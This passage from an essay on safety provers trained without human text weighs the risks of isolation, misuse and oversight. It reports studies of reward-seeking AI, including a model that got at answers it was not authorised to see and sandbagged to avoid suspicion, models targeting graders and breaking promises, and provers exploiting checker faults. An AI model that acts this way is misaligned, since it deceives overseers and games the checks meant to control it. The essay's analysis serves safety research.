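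A specification can also leave something out without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney had language models write some of their specifications, and one model wrote a condition about a set of records that the program left empty. The condition was true in the way that "every tool on this list is safe" is true of an empty list, so Dafny accepted it, and it also passed three additional quality checks. The problem did not arise when they hid the program's code from the model. This is a small example of ignorance improving an AI's work, although the model lacked knowledge of the program rather than of people.

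If engineers ask the prover to certify a fixed design, it can't make such gaps any worse, because they already exist and the prover can't affect whether the theorem is provable. The prover's knowledge matters when it also chooses the design. Suppose one in a thousand of the controllers that pass the check would fail dangerously in the real world. A prover that picked among them at random would choose a dangerous one 0.1 per cent of the time. A prover that understood the real machine and was trying to cause an accident could choose a dangerous one every time and still supply a valid proof.

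An isolated prover could not plan this, because it could not tell which controllers were dangerous. But it could still favor dangerous ones by accident. A search for the most efficient controller tends to use up the safety margin, as in the water tank example, so the controllers it selects may be the ones most likely to fail. Ignorance protects against sabotage, but engineers still need generous margins and monitoring to guard against this kind of accident.

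### Misuse and theft

Isolation does little to stop operators from misusing the prover. They can put knowledge of people into the problem themselves, as in Dalrymple's nervous-system example. Other misuse requires no knowledge of people. Kang and Kim argue that finding a proof and breaking into a computer are the same kind of search, since in both a model proposes candidates and a mechanical test shows which ones work. An operator could give the prover a program and ask for an input that makes the program do something forbidden. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists finding software vulnerabilities and cracking cryptographic systems among the things such an AI could clearly do.

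The yes-or-no oracle would make this harder, since it would reveal only that a vulnerability exists, not what it is. But an operator who controls the machine could remove that restriction, so access to the machine matters more than what the prover was trained on. Item 12.2 of *A list of core AI safety problems* calls for strict control of that access, but mainly to keep anyone from helping the AI escape.

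Proof checking gives no protection once someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the prover without a checker, with network access and with no limit on its output. But an isolated prover is still ignorant after it is stolen. The thief would have to teach it a human language before it could write fraudulent messages, which a pretrained prover could do straight away. Besides self-erasing hardware (item 12.3), Dalrymple wants worldwide limits on computing power, enforced by monitoring (item 11), in case someone else still obtains a dangerous system.

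If the prover is stolen, how much its ignorance helps depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. Language models that write persuasively are already freely available, so the thief would gain little from a prover's knowledge of people unless it was much better than theirs. The ability to find flaws in software would probably be more useful, and even an isolated prover might have it. A thief who also wanted to deceive people could connect the prover to an ordinary language model.

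## Is a system that never learned from people safer, or harder to oversee?

A prover's training data may also affect what goals it develops and whether people can detect them. A prover trained without human text can't learn from it how people deceive one another or how misbehaving AI is supposed to act, but it also lacks a language in which people can read its reasoning and correct it.

### The case against human models

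In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the 2019 essay that Hubinger relied on for STEM AI, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more research on artificial general intelligence that never builds a model of people. Artificial general intelligence means systems that could take on almost any intellectual task. Much safety research instead tries to have such systems learn what people want from what people say, do and approve of.

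The essay's main argument is that audits are more reliable when a system knows nothing about people. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and people test it on invented cities first. A design that looks good to the testers probably is good if the system knows nothing about people, but it may only look good if the system has learned what people approve of. The essay compares the latter system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

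A system that knows what engineers like could make their approval much less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and engineers approve all of those, along with any bad designs that look good. If one in ten of the bad designs looks good by luck, about 91 per cent of the approved designs are good (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05)). If the system knows what engineers like and nine in ten of its bad designs look good, the figure drops to about 53 per cent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45)).

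This argument was meant for systems whose work people have to judge by eye. How a design looks doesn't affect a proof checker, so the checker's audit of a finished design is independent whatever text the prover was trained on. The argument does apply to a prover that invents the design, because engineers will judge the design by looking at simulations. Even then, ignorance of people isn't a complete defence, because engineers who keep adjusting the system until its designs stop looking odd are selecting for designs that pass their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but think the selection pressure is weaker than it would be inside the system's own search.

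Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that knows about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them, whereas a puzzle solver would merely fail at puzzles. Isolated and pretrained provers are both like the puzzle solver here, since both earn rewards for accepted proofs. Isolation matters more for bugs that turn a system against its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them, and only the pretrained prover has such a model. They add that outsiders could extort a system that cares about human values by threatening those values, but this applies to an AI acting on people's behalf and hardly to either kind of prover.

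A detailed model of a person poses two further risks. It might be able to suffer, in which case running it could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". It might also contain something that pursues goals of its own, since people do. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this second risk only slightly. A prover trained on axioms is very unlikely to simulate a person, but proof search is already a search for means to an end, so leaving out human text does not remove goal-directed search.

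In their essay, Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the difficulties. They give theorem proving as an example of a task that has nothing to do with people, then ask how solving it would lead to a better future. In guaranteed-safe AI, the answer is that people and their modelling assistants turn safety questions into theorems. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, which counts against half-measures such as filtered internet text.

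### Where overseers can draw a line

By 2021, Garrabrant thought a different argument was stronger. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he imagined overseers with tools that give a rough picture of what a system is thinking about. These overseers might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If a system has no reason to think about people, overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning.

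This applies very well to a prover, because a system working on inequalities has even less reason to think about its engineers than one working on physics. In practice, though, it would be hard to recognise a thought about people inside a network that has no words for them.

Shah agreed that a system without human models would be further from manipulating anyone, but was concerned about the oversight people would have to give up. People can train a system on its results alone, which may contain very little information about humans. If they also judge how it reached those results, the system learns about them from their judgements. Shah guessed, with a figure he admitted making up, that judging a physics system's reasoning might increase the information it gets about people tenfold. For a sales or marketing system it would make almost no difference, since the task already involves a lot of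 information about people.

A prover's training data has no more to do with people than a physics system's does, so human feedback on its reasoning could easily become its main source of information about them. Developers therefore have to choose between keeping the prover ignorant of people by rewarding only accepted proofs and letting it learn something about them by having people correct its reasoning. Automated feedback, such as a penalty for long proofs, avoids the problem but covers only what someone can write as a rule.

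Garrabrant thought the two options carried different kinds of risk. A system that learns from people may become impossible to distinguish from a manipulative one. A system that learns by trial and error has to discover how to reason for itself, in a process more like evolution than teaching, and its reasoning may be alien and hard to understand. He wasn't sure which was worse and wanted research on both. Shah thought the plan with human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work, but he was comparing whole strategies for surviving the arrival of advanced AI, which is a much larger task than a safety prover's.

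Shah also expected a system's ignorance of people to stop protecting them once the system was intelligent enough. A system slightly smarter than people probably couldn't plan a betrayal without understanding them, but a vastly smarter one might seek more resources, study the outside world for that reason, and learn about people very quickly. This objection was to general systems that can gather information. A prover that runs deterministically, sees only formulas and starts afresh with each problem has little to study, however intelligent it is.

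Garrabrant was more worried by a system that reasons about agents in general, without knowing that people are an example. He called this "already scary, but not as scary" as human modelling. The concern applies to provers because game theory is part of mathematics. A prover trained on a formal library that covers it would learn about opponents, bluffs and threats, even if the library contained no psychology. Developers could leave game theory out, unless a safety specification needed it.

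### What text about AI does to a model

Internet text contains much about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model trained on it may learn to predict that an AI will behave badly, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving, and the other's described them behaving well when the stakes were high.

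Each test question described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain resources, for instance, or avoid shutdown. Tice and colleagues based some questions on articles, and wrote their invented documents about similar situations. They based others on textbooks and wrote no documents to match. The models chose the harmful action this often:

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
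|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that knew nothing about the subject would guess and choose the harmful action half the time, so the 45 and 51 per cent in the first column are close to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made no difference on the textbook questions. But removing the ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate of harmful choices on both sets of questions, which is hard to explain unless some of that discussion was a bad influence.

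Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in conversation and safety. When instructed to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

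Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and did not put them through reinforcement learning with automatic checking, which is how developers would train a prover. But the results suggest that filtering is a poor substitute for good examples. They also suggest that anyone who builds a prover from a pretrained model could take the simple precaution of adding text about AI systems that behave well. The comparison does not cover an isolated prover, because it has no concept of an AI assistant, good or bad, to imitate.

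#### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a well-behaved language model on narrowly unsafe data can make it misbehave broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues report that later work showed this can happen in realistic training too, and that their own documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent it. The best defences they know of come late in training. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask the model for the unwanted behaviour during training so that it doesn't learn to behave that way elsewhere.

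Emergent misalignment could be a serious problem for a prover pretrained on human text. A prover that earns rewards by exploiting a fault in its checker is, in effect, being trained to cheat in one narrow way. If it has learned from human text that cheats also lie and resist supervision, it might start to do those things too. An isolated prover could learn to cheat the checker just as thoroughly, but without those associations there would be far fewer other behaviors for the habit to spread to. This is one of the better arguments for isolation, although these experiments did not test a model trained without human text.

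### What people can read and steer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it proposed monitoring this reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating the user (the passage is quoted in a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*). Monitoring would work only if the reasoning was legible and reflected what the model was doing, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

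*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model needed some understanding of people to think of this, and people found out because it wrote its reason in English. An isolated prover would be much less likely to form such a plan, but if it did something similar, it would leave no written explanation.

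A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal everything. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3, Højmark and colleagues found that the models discussed their grader, the automated process that scores their work, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the model nor its instructions mentioned one.

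Monitors of that kind could also work on an isolated prover, because they need labelled examples but not necessarily words. Researchers could run the prover with a sound checker and with a deliberately flawed one, and see whether the prover's activity differs. A similar method showed that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently when they are easy to cheat in. But each monitor finds only what someone thought to look for, so it can miss unexpected problems that written sentences might reveal.

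Experiments on simpler systems suggest how hard such a prover might be to oversee. In the Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, agents trained by reinforcement learning developed ways of exploring, remembering and planning ahead that resemble those of foraging insects and rodents. The researchers could identify these only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience. A prover is easier to follow in one way, since every line of a formal proof has an exact meaning. But its reasons for trying one line rather than another, or for giving up on a theorem, remain hidden, and those reasons matter most if it might be withholding proofs.

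A shared language also helps people change how a model behaves. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The improvement extended to situations outside the training data and held up under adversarial pressure. This method wouldn't work on a system that understood neither the situations nor the traits. Developers of an isolated prover can only change its rewards, its problems or its network. That may be enough for a system that only searches for proofs, but it would be far too little for a general assistant.

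### Aiming at the grader

An isolated prover would learn almost entirely by reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on that idea. Such a model looks exactly like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what its developers want. To tell the two apart, they changed what the model believed about the grader:

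1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that swapped these preferences.
4. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

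A model should break the promise less often in the first copy than in the second if it follows its developers, and more often if it follows the grader. A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87 per cent of the time in the first copy and 9 per cent in the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A grader that favoured finishing the task about doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later on.

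The same trend appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly chose the style it believed the grader preferred over the style that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred. When the documents instead described users and leaders as preferring different styles, its choices changed relatively little during training.

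None of these versions of o3 had received safety training, so they are not the model that the public used. The effect may also not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

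#### Where the habit comes from

More importantly for provers, o3 was trained on text about graders, tests and AI training before its reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning makes a kind of behaviour more common if it tends to occur alongside high rewards, even if it didn't cause them. But this can only happen if the behaviour sometimes occurs during training. In a simulation with a fixed list of possible actions, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a trait can't become more or less common if none of the actions show it.

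Evidence from a real model supports this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes behaviours whose frequency changed dramatically during reinforcement learning. The model's developers best predicted these changes by combining how common each behaviour was beforehand with how much the reward favoured it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". A prover with random weights would start with no attempts in which it reasons about its grader, but a pretrained prover could easily start with a few, and training might multiply them.

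That head start does not last forever. A neural network has no fixed list of actions, so a prover that explores for long enough may find behaviour that nobody built into it. It could then learn a lot about its checker from rejected proofs alone.

#### Does variety matter?

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tried to describe such changes mathematically. Their framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on different models and training set-ups.

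*Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simplified model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model reasons about its reward in one attempt in 1,000, and those attempts succeed more often than its ordinary methods. Training makes such reasoning more common until the ordinary methods succeed as often. If the odds of such reasoning have grown sevenfold by then, it appears in only about 7 attempts in 1,000. Suppose instead that there are four environments, each needing different ordinary methods, and that reasoning about reward carries over completely from one to the next. Its odds then grow by a factor of 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401, and it appears in about 700 attempts in 1,000.

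The model rests on assumptions that *Physics of RL* describes as strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never helps the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. In the model, reward-seeking can also win in a single environment if it starts with a large advantage or improves much faster than the alternatives. Many skills that work everywhere are also harmless, such as arithmetic, an example given by a commenter.

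### One narrow environment

A prover trained only on proofs may still learn to seek reward, because its training is narrow in some respects but broad in others. It might practise on number theory, differential equations and the correctness of software, where a clever method for one may be useless for the others, but a fault in the checker works on all of them. The reasoning in *Physics of RL* suggests that this training would favour exploiting such a fault. Adding theorems about power grids, cars and medical devices would increase the pressure to do so.

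Language models learn such tricks without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with hidden loopholes, including one that let them tamper with their own reward, and the models often learned to exploit them. An isolated prover has the same incentive to cheat, though the models tested were not isolated provers.

If the checker is sound, a prover that optimizes for acceptance will behave identically to one that optimizes for valid proofs, and both are useful. Their behavior differs only where the checker has a fault. While o3 broke a promise to a supervisor to get the grader's approval, an isolated prover would submit bogus proofs. That is a serious failure in a safety prover, but a better checker can prevent it. It is hard to see how a system with no concept of a supervisor, a company or a computer would go beyond bogus proofs to get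 its reward.

Finding out what such a prover is aiming at would require new tests. The method that exposed o3's habits teaches a model false beliefs through documents, which an isolated prover can't read. The prover also couldn't answer the questions that Tice and colleagues put to their models. One possible test without words would use two checkers with different known faults, each marked by its own symbol in the problem. Developers could train the prover with both, then swap the symbols and see whether its proofs change to suit the checker that the symbol indicates. This would show whether the prover keeps track of its checker. To test for any other aim, people would first have to think of it and then find a way to express it in formulas.

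## How much proving ability is lost?

An isolated prover is worth overseeing only if it can find the proofs that engineers need. Leaving out internet text seems to remove almost all of a prover's ability in research mathematics. Pretrained models settled famous conjectures in 2026, while provers that began with axioms alone solved exercises from a logic textbook. Part of that gap comes from the fact that the latter had very little computing power. A proof that a pump controller is safe may also need far less ingenuity than a proof of a famous conjecture.

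### What pretrained models proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that Lean can check. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so people use approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, which usually makes it impractical for large cases. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said the AI had come up with a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

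In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The company's research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and had the proof by the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

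On 30 November, Anthropic followed with results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a new attack and results that support the security of some lattice systems. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that Lean checked the proofs.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models start with ordinary internet pretraining, so all of this work belongs at degree 5, where developers exclude almost nothing.

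### Starting from axioms

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo from random weights over five rounds of 200 conjectures each. They tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Minimo improved steadily on both as it trained. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which takes induction on m. The longest proof it found for any of its own conjectures had 11 steps.

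Ota and colleagues' agent proved nine of 30 problems from the same textbook, while GPT-5 proved about seven, even at its highest reasoning setting. This doesn't make the agent a better prover, and Ota and colleagues don't claim that it does. The agent had collected tens of thousands of theorems over six generations of training, whereas GPT-5 had one try at each problem in an awkward notation. The agent's logic also has no numbers, so it could not state the theorem about the car's brakes.

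AlphaGeometry is the most impressive system to have learned without human examples. According to Poesia and colleagues, a program generated hundreds of millions of geometry problems and their solutions, using only the axioms of geometry and a specialised solver. AlphaGeometry trained entirely on these and became very good at olympiad-level geometry. But people had to write the solver, and it works only for geometry. Minimo doesn't need such a solver, which makes it more general but much weaker.

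### Adding human proofs and mathematical text

A prover at degree 2 learns from proofs that people have written, without the prose. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained a prover called GPT-f on the main library of Metamath, the simple proof language that Omohundro used as his example. They tested it on about 1,000 theorems kept out of the training data. Some versions of GPT-f started from random weights, and others from models already trained on text. The table gives the share of theorems that each version proved.

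| Text read before the proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Web pages | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web pages, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web pages, then code and mathematics | 34.8% | 42.6% |

The most extensively pretrained version proved about a third more theorems than the version with no pretraining at the larger model size, and about a fifth more at the smaller size. Ordinary web pages account for most of the larger model's gain, which is surprising if pretraining helps mainly by teaching mathematics. Polu and Sutskever thought the models carried over features from pretraining that were useful for formal reasoning. They accepted that many of these features might be shallow and syntactic, but pointed out that adding mathematics helped more than adding code alone.

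The comparison puts the versions without text at a disadvantage, because the pretrained ones had trained on at least 260 billion tokens before their first proof, while the others trained on 18 billion in total. More training on the same proofs probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because 18 billion tokens was already about 18 passes over the library. No version trained on mathematics and code without first training on web text, so the experiment can't show how much degree 3 would help.

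#### AlphaProof

The best evidence about degree 3 comes from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's training in unusual detail. Its 3-billion-parameter network first went through about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text roughly 50 times. It then learned from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, and finally from its own attempts at about 80 million formal problems.

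Internet text still influenced AlphaProof through those problems. They began as about a million problems in ordinary language, and a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translated each into Lean in many ways. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with about 80,000 for AlphaProof's reinforcement learning. For the hardest problems, Gemini also wrote many simpler or related variants for AlphaProof to practise on. AlphaProof's network saw only Lean during this stage, but Gemini, a model at degree 5, had supplied nearly everything it practised on.

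Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because each was still a formal statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each. Gemini also proposed hundreds of candidate answers for problems that required an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

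#### What "from scratch" means

A prover built "from scratch" may still have been trained on a great deal of text. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe a prover that started from random weights but was first trained on 10 billion tokens of mathematical and code-related text from the web. It was then trained on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, followed by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 problems that other systems had translated into Lean. NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard collection drawn from olympiads and undergraduate courses.

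Small provers are not necessarily isolated either. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents Reaper-1, which has only 1.7 billion parameters and solved 79.9 per cent of the same test. It began as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained language model, and a second Qwen model with 8 billion parameters looks up theorems for it. The prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) was also developed from an earlier model, Seed-Prover, and its training included turning proof sketches in ordinary language into formal proofs.

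The next table compares these systems. "Putnam" refers to problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. These problems are much harder than most of those in miniF2F.

| System | Degree | What it learned from | Computing power for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo, from Poesia and colleagues | 1 | Axioms and its own conjectures | Five rounds of 200 proof searches | Proofs of up to 11 steps |
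| The agent of Ota and colleagues | 1 | Three axioms and one rule | About 8.6 million search steps | 9 of 30 textbook logic problems |
| AlphaGeometry, as Poesia and colleagues describe it | 1, plus a hand-written geometry solver | Hundreds of millions of generated problems | Not given | Highly effective at olympiad geometry |
| GPT-f without text, from Polu and Sutskever | 2 | Metamath proofs | 18 billion tokens | 31.6% of Metamath test theorems |
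| NanoProof, from Kripner and Straka | 3 | Mathematical web text, Mathlib, translated problems | About 10²¹ operations | 50.8% of miniF2F |
| AlphaProof, from Hubert and colleagues | 3, but with problems from a degree 5 model | Code and mathematical text, Mathlib, 80 million problems | 80,000 TPU-days for the main reinforcement learning | 99.6% of miniF2F, 56.1% of Putnam |
| Reaper-1, from Wang and colleagues | 5 | Qwen's pretraining, Lean proofs, about 25,000 problems | 60 GPU-days for reinforcement learning, plus Qwen's pretraining | 79.9% of miniF2F, 3.2% of Putnam |
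| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, as Hubert and colleagues report | 5 | A language model's pretraining, then formal proofs | Not given | 88.9% of miniF2F, 5.3% of Putnam |
| Seed-Prover, as Kripner and Straka report | 5 | A language model's pretraining, then formal proofs | Not given | 99.6% of miniF2F |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of late 2026 | 5 | Internet text and much else | Not public | Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, lattice results |

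Degree 4 is missing because the filtering experiments on biology and medicine did not test theorem proving. The scores are only roughly comparable, since the developers allowed different numbers of attempts and used different versions of the test problems.

AlphaProof does not fit the simple view that more internet text makes a better prover. Its training text was only code and mathematics, yet it did much better than two well-known pretrained provers of 2025. Its best scores took 500 TPU-days per problem, but even with two minutes on one TPU it solved 27.9 per cent of the Putnam problems it was tested on, about five times DeepSeek-Prover-V2's share. Its developers also spent a vast amount of computing power on practice, which may explain more of its lead than its training text does.

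NanoProof's low score may also partly reflect its limited computing power. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining a Qwen2.5 model took around 10²⁴ operations, about a thousand times NanoProof's entire budget. AlphaProof used more than ten thousand times as much computing power as NanoProof. Still, NanoProof outscored HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 prover with a similar design, using about a ninetieth of the computing power, so provers can now achieve much more on a small computing budget than they could then.

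### Why reading helps a prover

A prover trained on more text makes better guesses about the next step. Suppose a proof needs ten steps. A prover that picks a useful step half the time will complete the proof without a mistake about once in 1,000 attempts. If it picks a useful step 80 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in nine.

Practice can also improve these guesses. By the end of its training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. But a prover needs some successes to learn from. A step in Lean is a line of text, and a network with random weights would almost never write a valid one, which is why NanoProof learned from human proofs before it began to practise. Minimo and the agent built by Ota and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing from a list of legal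 moves. That works in a small formal system, but Poesia and colleagues warn that listing the moves could become very slow once the prover has a large library of theorems to use.

#### Lemmas

Human text and libraries also contain lemmas, which are theorems that people prove once and then reuse. Minimo has none and starts every proof from the axioms. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. Suppose ten lemmas form a chain in which each lemma's proof, after the first, uses the previous lemma twice, and the final theorem's proof uses the tenth lemma twice. This takes eleven short proofs with lemmas, but without them the theorem's proof contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the first lemma's proof.

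Ota and colleagues' agent shows that a prover can build its own library. After each generation, it picks out general theorems that are still hard for it to prove again, and these become single moves in the next generation. It ended up with 38. One is the rule that anything follows from A and "not A", which every logic student learns. Others are so odd that their use isn't obvious to a person. Even so, when Ota and colleagues gave GPT-5 the 38 theorems, it proved several textbook problems it had failed before.

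But 38 theorems of elementary logic are far less mathematics than Mathlib contains. By Kripner and Straka's count, it has over 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. The developers of an isolated prover could give it Mathlib without the English, as in the strict version of degree 2, so that it wouldn't have to rediscover all of that. This looks like the easiest way to recover some of the lost ability.

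A prover also has to learn when a proof needs a new intermediate result. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Reaper-1 better at this. Later versions introduced more intermediate claims and took fewer but larger steps. Reaper-1 had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text, so this doesn't show that an isolated prover would learn to do the same, but the improvement came from practice with a checker.

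#### Finding problems worth solving

A prover that sets its own problems can waste its practice on bad ones. Minimo learned to make conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. By the end of its training in group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof, at nine steps, was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Multiplying by e changes nothing, as with the number 1, so both sides equal e.

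The trouble is that "hard for me but still provable" depends on the prover. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) makes this point about automated exploration generally, where measures of interest depend on the system and its history and don't show what people would want to pursue. In theory, if theorems form a well-connected network, a conjecturer that moves through it at random is enough for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially, as Chen and Li show. In practice, conjecturers still drift towards contrived theorems.

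*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a remedy in which a language model solves problems, invents new ones related to theorems it hasn't yet proved, and gives lower scores to invented problems that are messy or needlessly complicated. Without the scoring, or without the unproved theorems as targets, the invented problems became degenerate and no longer helped. An isolated prover could have such targets, but it would not have learned a sense of elegance from human mathematics.

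Targets may be enough for a safety prover, because engineers already know what they want certified. They can write programs that generate thousands of similar systems for the prover to practise on. A pretrained model could also supply the practice problems, as Gemini did for AlphaProof, though its choice of problems might pass some information about the world to the prover.

### How hard are safety proofs?

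Safety proofs are often difficult because the system is large. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose verified code withstood sustained attack in tests on real systems, including a manned helicopter. People proved it correct years before AI could help much. Doing the same for other systems has been hard because the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

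A simple search can fail when the problem is large, however. Ammann mentions software in which several processes run at once and the proof has to cover every order in which their steps might occur. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of twenty steps in about 138 billion. Instead of checking each order, the prover looks for an invariant, as with the water tank. Here the invariant is a statement that starts out true and that no step can make false, so it covers all the orders at once.

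#### Loop invariants

Finding invariants for loops, the sections of a program that repeat, is the hardest part of software verification to automate. In *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, Laurent and Platzer (2022) trained a system called Looprl to do this without human proofs or theorems.

In one of their examples, x starts at 1 and y at 0. While y is below 1,000, the program replaces x with x + y and then adds 1 to y. The claim is that x is at least y when the loop ends.

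1. Try the claim itself, x ≥ y, as the invariant. After one more pass, it says that x + y ≥ y + 1, which is true only if x ≥ 1.
2. So add x ≥ 1. After one more pass, this says that x + y ≥ 1, which follows from x ≥ 1 if y ≥ 0.
3. So add y ≥ 0. Adding 1 to y never makes this false, so the search is over.

The invariant is all three statements together. Each failed attempt shows what is missing, so the search is fairly routine, although a real program usually has many possible additions at each stage. Laurent and Platzer wrote the general strategy by hand, in about a page, and left the choices open. One small network learned to make those choices, and another learned to generate programs to train the first. Each network had 1.6 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Reaper-1, and the training took 16 hours on one desktop-class machine.

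The researchers tested Looprl on a standard set of 132 short programs. To their surprise, the hand-written strategy and an ordinary search solved all 132 within seconds without a trained network. They therefore gave the network a harder test, in which it had to make every choice correctly at the first attempt. It succeeded on 61.5 per cent of the programs, compared with 18.4 per cent for random choices. A network that practised on problems from an untrained inventor succeeded on only 39.7 per cent, so good practice problems mattered a great deal here too.

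For these programs, one page of expert advice replaced whatever a language model might have learned from text. But each program has a single loop and uses only simple arithmetic on whole numbers. Larger programs contain many such tasks nested inside one another, which is why Laurent and Platzer wanted a network that rarely needs to search. If a program had five loops like these and the network's chances on each were independent, it would get all five right on the first attempt only about 9 per cent of the time (0.615⁵).

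#### Whole programs

On larger tasks, the available results come from pretrained models. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that language models could prove that a given program meets its specification in 96 per cent of test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the models also had to write the program, they succeeded 27 per cent of the time in Lean, 44 per cent in the programming language Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny.

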